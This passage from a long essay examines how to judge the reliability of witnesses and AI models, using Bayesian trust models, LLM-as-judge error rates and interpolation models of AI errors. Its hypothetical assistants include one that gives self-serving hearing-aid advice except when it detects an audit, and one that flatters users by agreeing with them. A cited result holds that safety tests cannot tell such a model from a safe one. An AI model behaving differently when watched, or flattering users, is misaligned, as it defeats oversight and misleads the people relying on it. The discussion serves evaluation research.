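Laplace then admitted that some errors may be more likely than others. A mistaken witness is more likely to confuse numbers that look alike, and a liar may have a motive for naming one number rather than another. He thought it would be very difficult to express this in a formula. The first kind of error is systematic and the second is strategic. A short-sighted witness might announce 79 when 19 came out, but probably not when 500 did. A listener who knows this can ask for a closer look whenever he hears 79, but that would not help if the witness were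 lying because he had bet on 79.

### Improbable events and lottery numbers

The same calculation was used in a long argument about miracles. David Hume held in 1748 that we should believe testimony to a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Richard Price objected that people rightly accept reports of very improbable things all the time. Earman explains in *The Bayes-Price Rejection of Hume's Straight Rule* that if testimony could not overcome a low prior probability, nobody could believe a newspaper that printed the winning number of a large lottery.

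Condorcet, in *Suite du mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, a memoir from the 1784 volume of the French Academy of Sciences, tried to do justice to both sides. In modern notation, his formula for a fact with prior probability *p* and a witness with truthfulness *t* is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)].

The formula goes badly wrong when applied directly to a lottery of 100,000 tickets. If a man who is right 99 times in 100 reports that ticket 256 won, the formula gives about a 0.1% chance that it did, though nobody would doubt him. Condorcet's remedy was to replace *p*, the ordinary probability of the event, with a "proper probability", which compares the event's probability with the average probability of the other possible events. Since every ticket has the same chance, the proper probability of ticket 256 winning is one half, and the formula then gives 99%.

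That answer is right if the man's errors are spread evenly, but Condorcet corrected the wrong quantity. The prior really is 1 in 100,000. The mistake is in the term (1 − t), which treats every false report as a report of ticket 256, when only one in 99,999 would name it. Condorcet's rule gives exactly the same result as keeping the true prior and spreading the witness's errors evenly over all the other possible events. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about how witnesses err, but that assumption is hidden in a number that seems to describe the lottery. Someone who follows the rule will still be 99% confident when the man owns ticket 256 and so has a motive to name it falsely.

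Laplace's second urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. The same witness, who tells the truth nine times in ten, announces that the white ball was drawn. The probability that he is right is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%, the same as for the liar who always names 79. He needs no motive to say "white", because it is the only false report he can give about a black ball. Drawing the white ball is as improbable beforehand as drawing number 79, yet his report of 79 would be 90% likely to be true if his false reports favored no number. A low prior therefore isn't enough to discredit a report, although Laplace concluded that testimony grows weaker as the reported fact becomes more extraordinary. It also matters what share of the witness's false reports would take the same form.

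McGrew makes a related point against the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who defends Hume with the example of Henry, a man who tells his friends about a series of chance meetings with celebrities until they stop believing him. Fogelin thinks the friends are right because the stories are so improbable together. McGrew replies that each story supports only its own meeting, but they all support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. She assigns a prior probability of 1% to each meeting and 1% to Henry being a liar. If a meeting happened or Henry is a liar, there is an 80% chance that he tells the story of that meeting; otherwise he never tells it. On those figures, one story raises the probability of its meeting from 1% to about 50%. After a second story, the probability that Henry is a liar is about 99%, and the probability of the first meeting falls to about 2%.

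### Affirming and denying

In 1835, speakers in the French parliament used a formula of Laplace's to argue that convictions by seven votes to five must include a great many mistakes. Three years later, in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages*, the statistician Jules Bienaymé objected that Laplace had used a single number for both the chance that a witness is right when a claim is true and the chance that he is right when it is false. A juror takes special care before writing the "yes" that condemns someone, but sees little risk in writing "no". He may therefore be wrong about innocent defendants much less often than about guilty ones, or the reverse, and a formula with one rate cannot represent that difference.

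With two rates, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, divided by the chance of saying yes when the answer is no. Statisticians call the first of these chances the sensitivity. The specificity is the chance of correctly saying no, so the ratio is

sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

When a language model grades other models' work, a single accuracy figure can hide how rarely it catches errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

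If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, its "valid" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid, and a "valid" verdict raises the probability only to 94%. The judge is still right 91% of the time overall, but a judge that accepted everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time.

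The judge's "invalid" verdict is more informative, because it is about six times as probable for invalid feedback as for valid feedback. But so little of the feedback was invalid to begin with that feedback the judge calls invalid still has roughly a two-thirds chance of being valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newer models in the study, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. Its overall accuracy would be about 82%, well below the first judge's, but its "valid" verdict is stronger evidence, because it is 1.8 times as probable for valid feedback as for invalid.

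The two rates also distort the scores that such judges produce. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula. If a share θ of a model's answers is correct, the share that a judge marks as correct is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers but rejects only 25% of incorrect ones, it would give a score of about 86% to a model that is right half the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating both rates from a set of answers that people have marked, then using them to calculate the model's true accuracy, θ, from the judge's score.

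Bienaymé doubted that anyone could do the equivalent for juries. Witnesses and jurors deal with many different kinds of fact, and their chance of being right could differ for each. Even much more detailed court statistics would leave more unknowns than equations. Researchers who test language models have an advantage because they can write questions with known answers, but the rates they find may not apply to other models or settings.

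In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers when acting as judges. With Fanar the imbalance was as much as twenty to one. ChatGPT did the opposite. A judge's error rates can also change with its instructions, which often include a few graded examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than that of human graders on one set of questions and 19.5 points higher on another. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. A likelihood ratio measured with balanced examples would therefore be wrong for a judge that had seen mostly acceptances.

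### Which cases to count

Venn's objection is more basic than Bienaymé's, because he doubted that a witness has a rate of truthfulness until someone chooses which of his statements to count. A witness who lies one time in ten also makes each statement in a certain tone of voice, on a certain subject, and perhaps with something to gain. Each of these facts puts the statement in a different class, with its own proportion of truths. Life insurers also have to choose among classes, but for them a few facts such as age and health make most of the difference. Venn thought the circumstances of testimony matter so much that no sensible listener would rely on the witness's general rate. He compared relying on it to using a mortality table to predict how long a soldier will live when he is already in the middle of a battle.

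How much even a well-measured accuracy rate tells us depends on the kind of question. A witness who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is only guessing, so under Bayes' rule his answer leaves the probability unchanged. But a witness who names the right number out of 1,000 half the time must know a good deal, and if his errors are spread evenly, his report raises the probability from 0.1% to 50%. Laplace noticed something similar with a witness who is right four times in ten. His announcement makes the number he names less probable than before if the urn holds two equally likely numbers, but more probable if it holds three. A language model's test score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the questions were multiple-choice and, if so, how many options they had.

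Venn also describes a gardener whom he trusts on ordinary matters. He believes the gardener who says that the dog has run away, but hesitates if the gardener says that it has gone mad, because fits are much more common than madness and most reports of madness are mistaken reports of fits. A common condition that leads people to make the same false report is enough to make the report less credible, even if the gardener is no worse at recognising a mad dog when he sees one.

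Venn shows that a listener cannot work out how far to trust a report by combining the witness's general record with the general record of such stories. Suppose a witness is right nine times in ten, and stories of the kind he is now telling are false 99 times in 100. Both figures could hold whether all of his own stories of this kind were true or all were false. The listener also needs to know how often witnesses like this one are right when they tell stories like this one. Venn adds that this third figure could be surprisingly high. For example, a naturalist who reports a monstrous animal may have taken more care over it than over an everyday observation.

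Venn concluded that the calculation would seldom produce a useful number. He saw some merit in trusting each witness at his general rate of accuracy, because the errors, though frequent in particular cases, would balance out over many statements. But a listener who did this would still believe the drug-blind assistant about medicines, where a single mistake could be ruinous.

His pessimism seems justified for witnesses in court, since nobody can have a person testify about a thousand similar accidents. But a tester can ask a language model a thousand questions about drug interactions and count how often it says "yes" when the correct answer is yes and how often it says "yes" when the correct answer is no. Testers can therefore get Venn's third figure for many kinds of question. They still have to choose the right class, and the figure holds only while the model and the circumstances stay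 much the same.

When a question has many possible answers, the tester also has to record which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a model gives the correct birthday for 60% of little-known people, and half of its wrong answers are 1 January. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year and the other wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining dates, an answer of 14 May is about 75% likely to be right, while an answer of 1 January is less than 1% likely to be. Someone who knows only that the model is right 60% of the time would trust both answers equally.

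## Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

A tester with an answer key can count how often a model is right. Most users ask a model questions because they don't know the answers, so even after a hundred conversations they may have hardly anything to check its answers against. They will still have an opinion of the model, based largely on how sensible its answers seemed. Philosophers and psychologists have worked out mathematically what happens to someone who judges a source this way, and the results are mostly discouraging.

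### Outcomes and expectations

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compared two strategies for judging a source. One, outcome-based estimation, compares the source's reports with answers known independently. The makers of a new pregnancy test, for example, can try it on many women, wait to see who is pregnant, and count the correct and false positives. A language model's user can do the same by keeping a tally. A mildly trusting user can start as if they had already seen two right answers and one wrong one, which puts reliability at 2/3. If they then check ten more answers and find nine right, the tally becomes eleven right and two wrong, and their estimate rises to 11/13, or about 85%.

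The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that a listener who misjudges the quality of his evidence will still converge on the truth if the pieces of evidence are independent and he is right about which way each one points. The last condition fails for the drug-blind assistant, so a listener who takes its answers about drug interactions at face value becomes more confident in the wrong answer the more he asks.

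Often there is no outcome to check. Some questions concern a single event, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy, and a court may hear a witness only once. Even when there is an outcome, somebody has to find out what it was. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that estimating reliability from outcomes assumes the outcomes are 100% certain, which threatens a regress, because the listener needs some reason to trust those too. Even a pregnancy is not observed directly, but inferred from a belly and later a baby. A birth is certain enough for any practical purpose, but a language model's answer is often checked against an answer key that somebody wrote, which can be wrong.

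Expectation-based estimation judges a source by how well its reports fit what the listener already believes. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, the listener should believe it very slightly more and trust the stranger a good deal less. This method seems reasonable, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) examined its two leading mathematical versions.

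### A perfect source or a coin-tosser

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed the simpler model in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The listener doesn't know which. Let *h* be his belief in a claim, *t* his trust (the probability he gives to the source being reliable), and *a* the chance that a randomizer says "yes". If the source says that the claim is true, the new belief and the new trust are

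h′ = h[t + (1 − t)a] / {h[t + (1 − t)a] + (1 − h)(1 − t)a}

t′ = ht / [ht + (1 − t)a].

Suppose the listener gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, is 60% confident that the source is reliable, and thinks a randomizer would say "yes" half the time. In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 50, and a reliable source says "yes" in 30 of those. A randomizer judges the other 20 true claims and says "yes" to 10. Randomizers also judge 380 false claims and say "yes" to 190. The claim is true in 40 of the 230 cases where the source says "yes", so belief in the claim rises from 5% to about 17%. The source is reliable in only 30 of the 230, so trust in the source falls from 60% to about 13%.

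The equations are easier to use in another form. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*. With a fair coin, trust therefore rises if the listener already thought the claim more likely than not, and falls if he thought it less likely. The new belief follows from the new trust, since a randomizer's word leaves the listener where he was:

h′ = t′ + (1 − t′)h.

### From always right to always wrong

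Real sources are seldom perfect or random. In a model that the philosopher Erik Olsson published in 2011, reliability can take any value *x* from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than a coin) to 0 (always wrong). A source below 0.5 is anti-reliable: it is wrong more often than chance, so a listener who knew this would do better to believe the opposite of what it says. The listener spreads his confidence over all these values in a distribution τ(*x*) with mean *m*. After a "yes",

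h′ = mh / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

τ′(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)].

The first equation is Condorcet's formula with expected reliability in place of the witness's truthfulness. Both assume that the source errs equally often about true and false claims, an assumption Bienaymé had already criticised.

The second equation amounts to keeping a tally of right and wrong claims without knowing the answers. If the listener who starts with two right and one wrong hears a claim he considers 5% likely to be true, his belief in it rises to 9.5%. If the claim is true, his tally should become three right and one wrong, an estimate of 75%. If it is false, the tally should become two and two, an estimate of 50%. He doesn't know which is correct, so he averages the two estimates, weighting the first by 9.5% and the second by 90.5%. His estimate of the source's reliability falls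 from 67% to 52%. An outcome-based listener would keep the same tally but would know whether to count the claim as right or wrong.

### Losing trust by being right

In both models, a source that knows more than its listener loses his trust by telling him surprising things, even if they are all true. The table shows this for a source that makes three true statements on separate matters, each of which the listener had thought only 5% likely. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, he starts 60% sure that the source is reliable, and in Olsson's, he starts with an expected reliability of 67%.

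| Surprising truth | Bovens–Hartmann: trust | Bovens–Hartmann: belief in the statement | Olsson: expected reliability | Olsson: belief in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 17% | 52% | 9.5% |
| Second | 1.5% | 6.4% | 42% | 5.5% |
| Third | 0.15% | 5.1% | 35% | 3.7% |

By the third statement, the Bovens–Hartmann listener gives what the source says almost no weight. The Olsson listener now regards the source as anti-reliable, meaning more likely to be wrong than right, so when it makes a third true statement, he believes that statement less than he did before hearing it.

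The listener is being reasonable, given what he believes. If only 5% of the claims he finds this surprising are true, most of the people who make them are wrong, and 190 of the 230 reports in the example were false. But 30 of the 230 were true reports from perfectly reliable sources, and each time his trust in the source fell to 13%. If he could have looked up the answer and found the claim true, his trust would have risen to 75%, because 30 of the 40 true reports came from reliable sources.

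Repeating the listener's own opinions has the opposite effect. Suppose he tells the agreeing assistant five things he is 80% sure of, and it agrees with each. If he thinks a randomizer would have agreed half the time, each agreement multiplies his odds that the assistant is reliable by 1.6, and his trust rises from 60% to 94% even though the assistant has given him no information.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Five AI agents attempted the problems, and software compared their numerical answers with the specialists'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50. Its score seemed lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When the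 researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected versions.

An answer key written by experts can contain mistakes, so "wrong" at first meant only that the model and the key disagreed. Suppose the experts' solutions are right 90% of the time, the model's answers are right 98% of the time, and the two never make the same mistake. They will disagree on about 12% of problems, and the model will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. The more accurate a model is relative to the experts, the weaker the evidence that a disagreement is the model's mistake. Chandra and colleagues could resolve the disagreements because the specialists could rework their calculations. A user who gets a surprising answer to a question outside his own field usually can't do that. Rechecking disagreements also doesn't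 reveal mistakes that the model and the expert share, because those answers are marked correct.

### What ten reports can teach

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether a listener who keeps adjusting its trust does better in the long run, even if it misjudges some sources along the way. In each run, a claim was either true or false, and the listener received ten yes-or-no reports about it from one source. The source's real reliability and the share of runs in which the claim was true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and each of the 441 combinations ran 1,000 times. The listener started with a 50% belief in the claim and trust of about two thirds in the source, and revised both after every report using one of the two models. Of two comparison listeners, one kept its trust at 0.66 throughout and the other knew the source's real reliability. The score was the same squared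 penalty as for the four assistants.

Listeners who revised their trust using either model ended up about as accurate as the one who never did. All three did badly when the source was anti-reliable. Olsson's model can represent a source that is always wrong, but a listener who starts out trusting doesn't discover that he has one. If such a source says "yes" about a false claim, the listener's belief in the claim rises above 50%. The next "yes" then agrees with what he believes, so his trust rises too, and he can't tell the source from one that is always right. Starting out neutral doesn't help, because a listener who expects the source to be right half the time learns nothing from its first report or any later one.

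More reports can't solve this. Suppose a source answers the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and says "yes" nine times in ten. Either the answer is yes and the source is 90% reliable, or the answer is no and it is 10% reliable. Both explanations fit the reports equally well, so the listener can choose between them only by how much he trusted the source to begin with. Under the simulation's starting assumptions, a listener who weighs all the evidence correctly is 83% confident of "yes" after ten such reports and 89% confident after a hundred, but his confidence never exceeds 90%. If he had initially thought 10% and 90% reliability equally likely, he would stay at 50% however many reports he heard.

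This is the bootstrapping problem. The listener needs to know how reliable the source is to judge its reports, but can learn this only from those reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem.

They also found a fault in the usual way of applying Olsson's model, which is to update belief and trust after each report and then forget how they came about. The result depends on the order of the reports. A listener who starts at 50% and hears three "yes" reports followed by three "no" reports ends up 56% confident of "yes". If the three "no" reports come first, he ends up at 44%. The early reports shape his view of the source, and he discounts the later ones for contradicting it. A listener with fixed trust would return to 50% in either case.

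The correct procedure is to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning each time. This removes the effect of order, but Merdes and colleagues argue that it also makes learning about reliability pointless. The listener judges all the reports by his original trust in the source, so what he has learned about it since then never affects his view of the claim. The procedure also makes Bovens and Hartmann's model too strict. In that model a perfectly reliable source can't contradict itself, so a single "no" among the "yes" reports proves that the source is a randomizer and makes all its reports on the question worthless. That would be far too harsh on language models, which often give different answers to the same question and can still be right most of the time.

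Adjusting trust also pushes people's opinions apart. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 listeners whose only aim was to be accurate. When listeners did not communicate, some groups that adjusted their trust ended up with some members practically certain that the claim was true and others practically certain that it was false. This never happened in groups with fixed trust. Communication increased polarisation, and when listeners also adjusted their trust, larger groups polarised more. Users of a language model could split in the same way. Two people who start with different opinions and get the same answers may reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is any good.

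Better background knowledge does help. In a second experiment, Merdes and colleagues told the listeners how often claims of this kind were true. When nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, the Olsson listener's estimate of reliability was close to the true value, and it did noticeably better than the other listeners with anti-reliable sources. But in these cases it relied so heavily on its expectations that it gave the reports almost no weight, and with highly reliable sources it did worse than it had without the extra knowledge. In *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) concludes that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can do better than a fixed guess when the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough.

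A language model user has one advantage over these simulated listeners, because he asks about many different things and is nearly certain of some of the answers. For those questions, expectation-based estimation is almost the same as checking outcomes, but the resulting estimate may not hold for subjects he knows less well.

### What people do

People seem to judge sources by what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 volunteers to rate the reliability of several speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. One speaker, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough, depending on the version. Ratings rose by about 0.5 points after expected claims and fell by about 1.1 after unexpected ones. A repetition with 79 people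 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, showed the same rise, but the fall was only 0.2 points and too uncertain to count for or against the effect.

In another experiment, 416 people read one or two claims by each speaker, without any mention of reliability, and rated only the last, such as the nurse's statement that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found it 0.6 points less convincing if the nurse had earlier recommended valium than if her earlier advice had been sensible. The participants never learned whether the claims were true, unlike in experiments that give people feedback on an AI adviser's answers.

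Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that people trusted a source less after it made an improbable claim, then more as other independent sources made the same claim. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts both changes. In the example with a 5% claim, the same report from a second, independent source would raise trust in the first from 13% to 34%.

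Collins and colleagues also asked how much people believed the claims themselves. Hearing a claim from someone they considered unreliable lowered their belief in it, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other. If they had thought the speaker was answering at random, their belief should not have changed, so this result favours Olsson's model. But the unreliable counterpart of the nurse was a drug addict, who had an obvious motive to recommend valium. Readers of that item may have been thinking about what this particular person would want to say, and not just how often he is right.

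### Adding the type of source and the situation

*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) uses the example of a politician to show why a single reliability figure is not enough. Suppose she has defended a series of her party's policies, and the listener knows that all of them failed. Her reliability is therefore low. Now someone asks her about a party policy that succeeded. A listener who tracks only reliability expects her to wrongly call it a failure, but a listener who has noticed that she sides with her party expects her to praise it. Young and de-Wit replace reliability with three variables: the source's expertise, the direction of its bias, and the strength of that bias. In their model, an unbiased source reports the truth if it is an expert and answers at random if it isn't, while a fully biased source says whatever suits its side.

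Scientists have a similar problem with instruments. Osimani and Landes object in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that Bovens and Hartmann's model leaves out systematic bias and the random errors that even a good instrument makes. A model of how reliable language models are needs to include both, along with errors that depend on context.

One way to include all of these is to replace the single reliability variable with a variable *T* for the type of source and a variable *C* for the situation, meaning the kind of question and the context in which someone asks it. The listener needs a list of possible types, a starting probability for each, and the local reliability r(*T*, *C*) of each type in each situation. After *n* answers that he has checked and found correct, the probability of each type is proportional to

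P(T) × r(T, C₁) × r(T, C₂) × … × r(T, Cₙ).

A wrong answer contributes 1 − r instead of r. The probability that the next answer is right is then the average of r(*T*, *C*) over the types, weighted by their new probabilities.

Suppose a user has one of the four assistants and thinks each is equally likely. He never states his own view, so the agreeing assistant always tells him the truth. For the others, r is as before: 0.9 everywhere for the random assistant, 0 on drug interactions for the drug-blind one, and 1/3 on hearing-aid recommendations for the self-serving one unless it detects an audit. Everywhere else r is 1. The self-serving assistant's habits are fixed here, though game theorists also model how such a source chooses its answers. The table gives the probability that the next answer is right after various error-free records.

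| Answers checked, all correct | Next answer on drug interactions | Next hearing-aid recommendation, without an audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% |
| 20 on other subjects | 68% | 78% |
| 20 on drug interactions | 99% | 68% |
| 20 hearing-aid recommendations in an obvious audit | 68% | 78% |
| 20 hearing-aid recommendations with no sign of an audit | 52% | 99% |

A listener who kept a single tally would have 22 right and one wrong after any of these records, and would estimate a 96% chance that the next answer is right, whatever the question. If the listener also took type and situation into account, the same 20 correct answers could support an estimate anywhere from 52% to 99%.

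Twenty correct answers on other subjects make the user slightly less confident about drug interactions than he was before he checked them. The random assistant would get 20 in a row right only 12% of the time, so he probably doesn't have that one. The others are flawless on most subjects, but one of them is always wrong about drug interactions. Adding a fifth assistant that never errs would make the effect smaller but not remove it, as his confidence would still fall from 78% to 75%. In practice, a model that does well on one subject may well be better than average on others, and a user who believes this should add types of assistant that reflect it.

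More answers of the same kind would not help. The drug-blind, agreeing and self-serving assistants all get every question on other subjects right, so a thousand such answers would leave them equally likely, and the figure for drug interactions would settle at two thirds. The audited recommendations would not help either, because the self-serving assistant passes every audit. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves more generally that if the context that triggers bad behaviour is rare enough in testing, a safe model and an unsafe one will usually produce the same test results, and no analysis of those results can reliably tell them apart.

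The extended model also accounts better for agreement. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the user's trust rose from 60% to 94% after the assistant agreed with five of his views, each of which he was 80% sure of. The extended model lets him take into account that he stated his view first. The agreeing assistant would have agreed all five times. An assistant that is always right would have done so only if he was right all five times, which has a probability of 33%. The agreements therefore triple the odds that he has the agreeing assistant rather than one that is always right.

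When the user can't check the answer to a yes-or-no question, he can replace r in the formula with hr + (1 − h)(1 − r), as in Olsson's model. Surprising truths then count against a source again, and the user's starting assumptions matter more. Even with checked answers, he has to think of the possible types himself. If he has never considered that an assistant might consistently miss drug interactions, that type has a probability of zero, and no record can raise it. He also has to recognize which situation he is in. This is easy when the situation depends on whether the question is about medicines, but harder when it depends on whether the assistant suspects an audit.

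Once he has a list, though, he can choose questions that the types would answer differently. If the drug-blind assistant is wrong about every drug interaction, a single correct answer about one rules that type out.

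## Finding the subjects on which a model errs

The drug-blind assistant's weakness is unusually easy to detect, because it gets every question about drug interactions wrong. Real models usually get some questions right even on their worst subjects, and nobody provides a list of those subjects. Users have to work out where a model errs from published tests, their own checks, or something about the question itself.

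### Choosing the average

Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen with lithium. His question is a medical question, a question about drug interactions, and a yes-or-no question about two common drugs. The assistant's accuracy may differ across these classes of question, and choosing which class to use when judging its answer is the reference-class problem, which Venn raised for human witnesses.

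Narrow classes of question are more relevant but contain less evidence. Suppose an assistant got 920 of 1,000 medical questions right, but only 6 of the 10 about drug interactions. The 92% comes almost entirely from other kinds of question, and the 60% rests on so few answers that the true figure could easily be anywhere from 31% to 83%. A reasonable compromise is to start from the broad figure and adjust it using the ten answers. Treating the broad figure as worth ten answers gives (9.2 + 6)/20, or 76%. The more the assistant's accuracy varies between medical topics, the less weight the broad figure deserves.

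The people who write a test also choose a class of questions, and their choice can change the score a lot. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If the test had included its 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the model would have scored below 40%.

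Test questions also differ from ordinary ones in ways that probably make the model look more reliable than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on, so the training tasks may closely resemble the test. Tests also mostly leave out vague requests, which are common in real use.

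### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans uses a model to explain how a user can encounter more errors than an average suggests, even when nobody has biased the test. In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line (as a Brownian motion), so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ.

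The AI has the correct answer at certain points scattered along the line. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off the value, which is the best guess available. If the known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at *x* is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length. A gap four times as long therefore has errors four times as large, and it also takes up four times as much of the line.

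To show what the extra length does, Gans describes a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. Short spans are stiff and long ones sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under his feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If he needs spans under 6 metres, the engineer's figure would wrongly reassure him. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the average gap that a user experiences is

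average gap × (1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge it is 3/5, and 5 × 1.36 is 6.8. With evenly spaced points the CV is 0 and the two averages agree. With points placed at random (a Poisson process) it is 1, so the user's average gap is twice the ordinary average. A test with one question from each gap would then report only half the squared error that users actually get.

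### More points, and better places for them

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more known points. Doubling the points shortens the spans of the bridge to 1 and 4 metres and halves the walker's average span to 3.4 metres. Errors shrink, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. If the points are placed randomly, the user's average gap is twice the ordinary average, however many points there are. This may be why people keep running into surprising failures while test scores rise.

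It also matters where the new points go. Suppose ten metres of the original bridge consist of a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. Adding one support in the middle of the long span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding it in the middle of the short span cuts that average only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose reputation depends on it has no reason to prefer the more useful repair.

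Measurements of how long a task models can complete show a similar pattern. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes tasks by how long they take a person. The length that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a factor of 240. But from GPT-4 onwards, the length that a model completes 80% of the time has stayed at about a fifth of the length it completes half the time. Someone who wants Mythos to succeed four times in five can therefore rely on it only for tasks of up to about three hours.

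### Seeing the gaps, or learning where they are

A user who can't see the gaps has to use the AI for every task or not at all. Let *q* be the largest expected squared error at which an answer is still worth using. With λ randomly placed points per unit of length, the average squared error is 1/(3λ), so he should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least that large. A user who can see the expected squared error on each task does better, because he can rely on the AI where that error is below *q* and ignore it elsewhere. Suppose the AI is just poor enough that the first user would gain nothing from adopting it. Gans's formulas imply that the second user would rely on it for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of what a perfect AI would give him. His advantage over the first user shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer answers to avoid.

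In practice, users have to learn the local error by checking answers. Gans assumes that each check gives a noisy measurement of the error at one task, and that the user expects similar tasks to have similar errors. A good plan is to check next the task whose error the user is least sure of. After enough checks, the user's greatest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most proportional to γ/*t*, where *t* is the number of checks and γ measures the most they could reveal. When tasks can differ in more ways, γ grows faster and this bound falls more slowly. For a moderately smooth pattern of errors (a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2), halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten.

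Gans calls this a speed limit on learning. But the theorem limits how much uncertainty can remain, so it guarantees a diligent user some progress and does not prove that nobody could learn faster. Even so, an accountant who asks the same few questions about the same kind of invoice could plausibly learn where an assistant errs fairly soon, while someone who asks it about everything may never do so. How well real users learn this is an empirical question.

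A map of a model's errors can also go out of date. Cautious users stop giving the AI tasks that an old version got wrong, so they may never discover that a new version gets them right. Gans assumes that an update never makes a model worse at any task. Real updates can, and users who rely on the old map will then also trust the model on tasks it now gets wrong.

### What the model leaves out

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, and many answers are simply right or wrong, so squared error doesn't fit them well. In the model, the AI is never wrong at a known point and guesses as well as possible everywhere else. Known points are equally dense on average along the whole line, so no subject is systematically neglected, even though neglected subjects are what a user most needs to find. Gans mentions varying the density as an extension.

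The doubling of the average gap also depends heavily on assuming that users' questions fall evenly along the line. But people ask a lot about well-known things, which training text covers best. If the walker spent 80% of his time on the short spans, his average gap would be 3.2 metres, better than the engineer's 5. So whether users meet more or fewer errors than a test suggests depends on how obscure their questions are.

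Gaps in coverage may not be the only cause of uneven performance. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which every correct answer is known. The networks had to predict the next round from earlier ones, and the prediction depended on whether a sum of weights counted as low, middling or high. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the level Tsiokos had set as a pass. Yet on some specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, and the sums they misclassified were mostly near the cutoffs. Nobody knows yet whether large models behave this way. If they do, a taxpayer should be more careful with an answer when his income is just above the limit for a tax relief than when it is far above.

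### Whether people can guess what a model finds hard

An obvious shortcut is to assume that models fail on the questions that people find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives every question a difficulty β and every model an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

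1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

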